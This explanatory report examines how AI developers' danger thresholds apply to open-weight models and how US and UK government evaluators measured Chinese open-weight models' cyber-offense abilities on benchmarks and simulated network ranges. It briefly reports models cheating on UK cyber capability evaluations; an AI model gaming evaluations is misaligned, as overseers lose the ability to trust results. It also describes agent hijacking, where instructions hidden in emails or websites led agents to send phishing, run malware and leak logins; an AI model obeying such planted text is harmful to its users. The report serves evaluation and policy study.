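None of the three policies forbids publishing the weights of a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats publication as a change in how people can use a model, which may call for a new assessment even if the company has already assessed the closed version. The advice to test with fine-tuning also applies to open-weight releases. OpenAI followed it by fine-tuning gpt-oss for misuse, as a test, before releasing the weights.

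If gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have struggled to justify releasing it under its own rules. Under those rules, OpenAI can argue that a High model is safe enough because users cannot get the dangerous ability out of it, because monitoring will catch misuse in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. Once the weights are public, only the first argument is available. Refusal training gives it little support, since users can remove that training, and whether a rating should take removable safeguards into account is disputed. OpenAI also lists methods that remove dangerous knowledge from the model, such as filtering the training data, and their effects would at least remain in the published weights.

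Google explicitly allows for open release. For each critical capability level, it recommends how well a developer should protect the weights against theft, but it may accept less protection if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This exception even covers models that could fully automate Google's AI research teams, for which it otherwise recommends exceptional security. Google would still have to judge the remaining risk of harm acceptable before releasing such a model. It acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards, but it does not explain how to weigh the benefits against the risks.

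Anthropic's policy covers the theft of weights but not their deliberate release. At its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither its products nor the theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that publishes its weights gives them to everyone, so it could make this argument only if the model were safe in anyone's hands with its safeguards removed. The policy has no equivalent recommendation for a model whose main danger is hacking.

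### Whom the thresholds bind

These policies are promises companies make about their own models. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

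Google reviews its models internally. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest version as an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment, with little accountability to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's process is broadly similar, since everyone who decides on a rating works for the company or sits on its board. Still, the pauses in August show that a company can lose time and money under its own voluntary policy.

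Most developers of the open-weight models in dispute do not appear to have made such promises. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, though it includes companies from outside the United States, such as South Korea's Naver, and companies that release open-weight models, such as Meta.

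The list cites a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so one of the four companies could have published a policy since the list was compiled. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has drawn up red and yellow lines for dangerous abilities, but they do not bind the four companies. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill. If Z.ai has no published threshold, though, outsiders cannot know what test result would have made it cancel the release.

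An open-weight model that crosses a threshold could nevertheless make the closed developers less strict. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it considers other companies' models that have crossed its thresholds and how well those companies protect them. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. To do so, it has to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google similarly reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a comparable model with few safeguards is already public.

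Anthropic also allows for such arguments, but when they play a major part in a decision, it requires approval from its board and from a separate trust that helps oversee the company. So a finding that GLM-5.3 has crossed OpenAI's High level would place no duty on Z.ai, and it could give OpenAI grounds to relax some of its own duties.

OpenAI has since asked for standards that would apply to everyone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal for shared capability limits by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and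 misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

For now, when an open-weight model is said to have crossed a danger threshold, the threshold is usually one that the model's developer never adopted. If GLM-5.3 meets OpenAI's definition of High, OpenAI could not have released it under its own rules without strong safeguards against misuse, but Z.ai was free to publish it without them.

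## How far behind: the US government's tests from DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published four evaluations covering six open-weight Chinese models. Each time it compared the models with American ones, and in 2026 it also estimated how long ago American models had performed about as well.

### DeepSeek's early models and Kimi K2 Thinking

In the first evaluation, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of DeepSeek's three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where NIST says the best American model solved over 20% more.

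CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The table shows the percentage of tasks the main models solved on five of the eight benchmarks CAISI reported.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
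| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |

V3.1 trailed the best American model by at least 30 percentage points on CVE-Bench, which requires exploiting known flaws in web applications, and on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. It also trailed gpt-oss on both cyber benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, which requires fixing real software problems, it trailed the best American model by only 12 points.

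CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its progress was too uneven for a single figure to show well how far behind it was. It solved 14 percentage points more of CVE-Bench than V3.1 did, but no more of Cybench. On one of two mathematics tests, it slightly outscored GPT-5.

CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek also covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

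These results matter mainly to people who use DeepSeek's models for ordinary work. A criminal who runs an agent to attack others is much less exposed to hijacking, because he controls most of what the agent reads. The developers' cyber thresholds are based on how much a model helps an attacker, so a model can be very easy to hijack and still be well below them.

DeepSeek's results do not hold for every Chinese model. In 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, using four malicious tasks with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. None succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones, though this test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

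### One score from many benchmarks

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026. Its main finding was that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
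| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| **Combined score** | **800 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **1260 ± 28** |

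A simple average of the percentages would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others. CAISI calculates the combined score with a method based on item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

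p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The formula is simpler when written in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

So adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For the V4 Pro evaluation, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gives equal weight to each of the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. It then converts the abilities to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, and a lead of G points multiplies the odds by 10^(G/400).

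A lead of 200 points, almost exactly the gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro, multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6's odds are then 3.2 to 1, so it succeeds in 3.2 of every 4.2 attempts, or about 76% of the time. The same lead makes less difference, in percentage points, on very hard or very easy tasks. A 10% success rate becomes 26%, and a 90% rate becomes 97%.

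The method describes a model's ability with one number, which fits V4 Pro poorly. A model 199 points behind should do worse on every benchmark, but V4 Pro slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on four of the nine: FrontierScience and all three in mathematics. The mathematics scores have little effect on the comparison because all the models scored close to 100%. Most of the 199-point gap comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

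### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI plots each model's combined score against its release date and fits a straight line through the American frontier models. A model counts as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI starts the line at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering.

On the chart, V4 Pro reached 800 points in April 2026, about eight months after the American line reached the same height. That gap is its lag. CAISI's comparison of individual models gives a similar answer, because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

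The lag is the gap in points divided by the number of points the American line rises each month. V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 were exactly on the line and the line rose 57 points a month, the lag would be 460 / 57, or about eight months. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score could change the lag by about half a month in either direction, before counting any uncertainty about the line.

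The lag in months depends partly on how fast the American line rises. If it rose only 40 points a month, the same 460-point gap would become a longer lag of eleven and a half months, even though V4 Pro would be no worse at any task and no further behind GPT-5.5 in ability.

### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* lists some of them. V4 Pro scored 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 88.8% for Opus 4.6, and had a higher rating than GPT-5.4 on Codeforces, a programming contest site. It scored lower than Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with 37.7% to 40.0%.

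DeepSeek's technical paper says that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the real gap feels larger.

CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop those on which V4 Pro did well, whereas a developer can choose which results to publish after seeing them all. Two of the benchmarks were also held out, meaning their tasks were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on them. On these two, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 percentage points on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 and by 16 on PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

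Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on public tests, but V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The benchmarks it did badly on mostly required long work with tools or abstract reasoning, while those it did well on were mostly short science and mathematics questions. Nine benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from that of task type. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones do, but he calls it naive to explain their success that way.

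CAISI got about the same GPQA-Diamond result as DeepSeek reported, so they disagree mainly about which tests to use. On SWE-Bench Verified, however, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and limits on the amount of text a model can process.

### GLM-5.2

For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted two sets of scores, one for all domains and one for cyber alone. It named the closest American models but didn't give a lag in months. GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) overall and like Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) in cyber. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so these matches imply lags of about six months overall and four months in cyber.

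The strongest closed models were still well ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber tests. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the challenges, compared with 66% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, it scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI ran these tests with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off.

In ExploitBench, CAISI's testers gave a model credit for each of 16 capabilities it demonstrated, from reproducing a crash to running any code it chose, and reported the share it achieved across 41 flaws. GLM-5.2's score of 21% therefore counts partial progress, and does not mean that the model could take over the browser engine through a fifth of the flaws.

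Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI disagreed, again because of PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 42%. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the May evaluation.

Some of the apparent drop in the overall lag, from eight months to six between April and June, may be due to CAISI's different mix of tests. The GLM-5.2 scores exclude ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst benchmarks, and include ExploitBench, which CAISI had not run on V4 Pro. Outside cyber, the two models scored within about two percentage points of each other on every benchmark.

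### Objections to the method and the politics

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three benchmarks, each with a problem, account for most of V4 Pro's deficit. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest with item response theory. PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot check it. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The cyber estimate matters most here because CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only cyber benchmark in the May results.

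They prefer the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a similar statistical model to combine around 40 benchmarks, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. On that index, the gap has stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek R1. CAISI's estimate of eight months is just outside that range, so the two methods agree better than the argument suggests. Their results differ more on the trend. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reads it the same way and contrasts it with a steady gap on Artificial Analysis's index.

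Some evidence supports CAISI's use of held-out tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of it. Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks Artificial Analysis added, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. But one of those benchmarks measures how often a model makes things up, so the rebuild changed what the index measures as well as how much of it is secret.

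Brand and Lambert also criticize the simple scaffold. Developers train models to work in particular coding tools, so a tester who uses a generic loop with a fixed budget will underestimate them. CAISI answers that using the same scaffold and budget makes the models comparable. That is reasonable for measuring a lag if better tools would help both sides about equally. But it does not show what GLM-5.2 can do for a determined attacker, who would use whatever tools worked best. Brand and Lambert disagree about the gap between open-weight models and the frontier, which Brand thinks is smaller in practice than Lambert does.

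The evaluation's politics drew harsher criticism. In the press release for the 2025 evaluation, Lutnick called the Chinese models "adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who develops models with few restrictions and has an interest in open release, calls the evaluation a political hit piece. He argues that CAISI used secret benchmarks, failed to compare DeepSeek with other open models, and blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running its models locally.

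Hartford is right that a downloaded model need not send anyone's data to China, and that outsiders can't check results from private benchmarks. But one of the models CAISI used for comparison, gpt-oss, is open-weight. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's models by running the weights locally, so the results do not depend on DeepSeek's own service. V3.1's large deficits in cyber were on CVE-Bench and Cybench, which are both public.

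CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in performance and price. That finding and GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking make it hard to believe that CAISI simply set out to make Chinese models look bad.

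Politicians can still draw conclusions from the results that the tests don't support. The *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (June 2026) cites the V4 Pro evaluation in a passage about helping developers avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms", but that evaluation measured capability and cost, not safety.

### A moving gap and a fixed threshold

A lag in months compares open-weight models with the frontier, and both keep improving, so the lag alone doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. If an American company releases a better model tomorrow, GLM-5.2 will fall further behind the frontier, but anyone who has downloaded it will be able to do the same things with it as before.

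Tom's Hardware reports a recent Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months as their developers lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models, which they are widely believed to train on. Such a delay would ease concerns about the next Chinese model, but it would not reduce the harm that someone could do with GLM-5.3.

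Open-weight models can also improve a lot even when their lag is small. DeepSeek R1 solved 17% of the Cybench exercises, and V3.1, released seven months later, solved 40%. If a threshold had been set at 30%, DeepSeek's models would have crossed it in those seven months whether the American lead was growing or shrinking.

A danger threshold would be a horizontal line on CAISI's chart, but nobody has worked out where to draw it. A threshold for cyber attack would have to be on the cyber chart, because the overall score also includes mathematics and science. That difference is why GLM-5.2 was about six months behind on one chart and four on the other.

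There is also no agreed lead that would count as safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer from any of them.

Evaluators can assess a model's risks without measuring how far it is behind the frontier. DeepSeek commissioned an independent safety evaluation of a later version of V4 Pro, published in November as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI, which advises on AI safety and governance, designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings.

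CAISI's own scores are most informative about thresholds when one of the models compared has already been rated against them. OpenAI had found that gpt-oss was below its High threshold in cyber, and V3.1 did worse than gpt-oss on both of CAISI's cyber benchmarks. This is some evidence that V3.1 was also below High, though an attacker might have got more out of it than CAISI did. Kimi K2 Thinking was harder to place because it scored higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but lower on Cybench. CAISI compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with much stronger closed models and left gpt-oss out of those results.

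## Simulated network attacks: the UK tests and the joint assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI's cyber scores come mostly from separate exercises, each with its own small target. A real intrusion requires a chain of steps, each depending on the one before, so an agent that does well on single exercises can still fail partway through. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on both single exercises and chains of steps. In July 2026 it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and then, jointly with CAISI, for Kimi K3.

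### Narrow tasks and ranges

UK AISI's short exercises, which it calls narrow cyber tasks, each test a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a web application, breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. The full suite has 96 tasks, but the institute uses 70 to compare new models with old ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these 70 by the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

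| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Its score is its average success rate. The suite has few expert-level tasks, so a single task accounts for an eighth of the score at that level.

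Short puzzles also leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticizes them as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. UK AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The security company SpecterOps says in *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) that it helped build The Last Ones.

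In The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original setup as a ReAct scaffold with the tools of Kali Linux, a security-testing operating system. A run can use 100 million tokens, 40 times the allowance for one attempt at a narrow task, and the scaffold condenses earlier work so the model can continue.

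The two kinds of test can rank models differently because small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and the agent cannot retry any of them. An agent with a 95% chance of getting past each step completes the attack 19% of the time (0.95^32), while one with a 99% chance completes it 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, so these numbers are not predictions, but two models with similar scores on short tasks could easily get very different results on a simulated network.

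### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. UK AISI found the same matches when it used all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens for each. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in cyber using different tasks, so the four-month estimate does not depend on one institute's choice of tests.

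Both models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. Results on the institute's other ranges were broadly similar.

UK AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose lag on The Last Ones must be more than seven months. Its figure of 6 to 10 months for 2025 comes from internal tests that it has not published in detail, so outsiders cannot check how much the gap has narrowed. The institute treats results from its simulated networks as weaker evidence than results from its narrow tasks because it has fewer simulated networks.

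Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, thinks the weaker results on ranges reflect a broader limitation of open-weight models. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that they can look strong on the surface but lack some of closed models' ability to generalize. This fits the result, but so does a small difference in skill, which would compound over a long chain of steps into a large difference in progress.

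The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

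An attacker could therefore buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but the extra runs would help little if they all stalled at the same point. The savings matter more for tasks the cheaper model can already do. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performs roughly as well as Opus 4.6 for less than half the price.

### Kimi K3 on The Last Ones

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and got much further through the range. The table compares it with GLM-5.2, the leading American models in July, and Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview results are from April and come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the number of completed runs.

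| Model | Average step reached | Completed runs | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 26% to 88% and 35% to 93% |

UK AISI / CAISI do not name the leading American models, as Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, but they report that four closed models had already completed the range in earlier tests. Kimi K3's average is higher than its typical result because one of its ten runs completed the range. If that run counts as 32 steps, the other nine reached about step 15 on average, slightly less than halfway.

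Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed. The lower end of Kimi K3's interval is the completion rate p at which one or more successes in ten runs would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025

This gives a rate of about 0.3%. The upper end is the rate at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025

Here the answer is about 45%. The difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying. At 45%, two attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. Reaching a better than even chance takes seven attempts at 10% and about 230 at 0.3%. The single completion proves that Kimi K3 can finish the range, but is weak evidence of how reliably the model can do so.

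The runs are more useful for comparing Kimi K3 with the leading models. If Kimi K3 had the same true completion rate as the model that succeeded six times, a split at least as uneven as six successes to one would occur by chance only about 6% of the time. For the model that succeeded seven times, the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one is about 2%. Kimi K3 is therefore probably less reliable than either model. It also reached a much lower step on average, which supports this conclusion.

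Mythos Preview is harder to distinguish from it. A split in completed runs at least as uneven as three to one would occur by chance more than half the time, so those runs alone give no good reason to call either model better. Mythos Preview still completed more steps on average, 22 to 17.

### ExploitBench and the step from a crash to control

The joint assessment also included ExploitBench, on which the gap was much clearer. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) explain that many earlier tests counted a crash as a successful attack, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. They divided an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 milestones on five levels. At the first level, the model only has to reach the faulty code, and at the second it has to trigger the fault. At the third, it gains limited control over memory inside the engine's sandbox, a protected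 area meant to contain attacks, and at the fourth, over memory outside the sandbox. At the fifth, it takes over the program and runs code of its own choosing (arbitrary code execution).

The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. In Lee and Brumley's version, it has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call. The grading software runs the model's attack on clean copies of the engine and sets random challenges, so the model cannot pass just by claiming success.

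Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Neither Chinese model achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 therefore came entirely from milestones short of arbitrary code execution.

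Zero out of 41 is firmer evidence than one out of ten. If Kimi K3 could fully exploit 9% of flaws like these, it would fail on all 41 in only about one of every 50 such tests. However, the result applies to known flaws in one well-protected program, and many criminals attack easier targets.

The size of Kimi K3's gap depends on which closed models it is compared with. It scored 44 points below the July leaders, but only 9 points below GPT-5.5 and 6 below Opus 4.8, which scored 41% and 38% in CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2. Comparing scores across the two reports is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier one and 24% in the joint one. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the gap opened when the best American models improved again, and that Kimi K3 was not far behind some closed models that were still quite new.

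Its failure to achieve full control on ExploitBench does not show that it was below OpenAI's High threshold either. In Lee and Brumley's main test, GPT-5.5 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any flaw, though it came close on one and succeeded on it when they ran the model in OpenAI's own coding tool. By then OpenAI was treating its leading models as High in cyber. Some of those ratings were precautionary, so GPT-5.5's record does not prove that a model with no successes is above the threshold.

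Mythos Preview, by contrast, achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the same test. The number of completed runs on The Last Ones barely distinguished the two models, but Mythos Preview was much better than Kimi K3 at building browser exploits. This may be because an agent can complete The Last Ones without that skill, using weaknesses the designers built into the network.

Kimi K3's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, so CAISI's combined cyber score for the model comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than its scores for other models. There is no published score for Kimi K3 on UK AISI's narrow tasks, which were the stronger half of the evidence about GLM-5.2.

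### What the simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or security software, and agents face no consequences for setting off alarms. It also has a route to the goal deliberately built in. Kimi K3 completed the test once. From this, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. UK AISI reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April.

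These omissions may make repeated attempts look more useful than they are. An attacker who needs seven tries to get through a real network might be caught on the first. But criminals can choose from many networks and need only one with poor defenses. They can also step in when an agent stalls, whereas the institute's agents had to work without help. Results from the range are therefore weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, and they may understate what a skilled person could do with the same model against a badly defended one.

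A network this exposed is not a convincing example of the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's description of High. Completing The Last Ones, even on every attempt, would therefore not show that a model had met that part of the definition.

Some of Kimi K3's successes may also have come from cheating. Two days before the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That is a reason to check how a model succeeded before treating its successes as evidence of skill. Outsiders can't do this for Kimi K3 because the figures come without a public record of its runs.

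### Zero Energy and the missing tests

After testing Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI said it planned to simulate hardened networks with active defenses. It has since built several harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build this one too, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

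Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separately administered groups of systems, with protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on the machines. The agent starts without login details and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route, so the agent has to find one the designers did not intend.

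UK AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, the institute announced that two had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not cut short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 74%, using the same kind of interval as for Kimi K3.

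GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models carried out original security research during the attack, forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. UK AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

Some of the conditions favored the models. A network configuration error gave them more initial access than the testers had intended. One of Windows' built-in protections was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation, and no human or AI team responded to the attack. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against misuse. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* that UK AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can do more than it observed. That is plausible for their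 skill at research, but because of the configuration error, the test does not show how well they would have done with the intended access.

There is no published result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy. The three models named in the December results all belong to OpenAI, and UK AISI says it plans to test models from other companies. If an open-weight model solved Zero Energy, that would be much better evidence of High ability than completing The Last Ones, because Zero Energy's target is at least partly hardened. Failure would be less informative, because GPT-5.6 Sol also failed even though OpenAI's leading models before Astra were at High.

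Neither institute has published a retest of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the weights after the July assessment, as TechInformed reports, which removed the hosting problem. UK AISI had said it intended to test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once that happened. The joint assessment, updated on August 12, still describes its findings as preliminary and reports only the selected tests. In late November, UK AISI's blog listed no new test of Kimi K3 and no range results for any other open-weight model since July.

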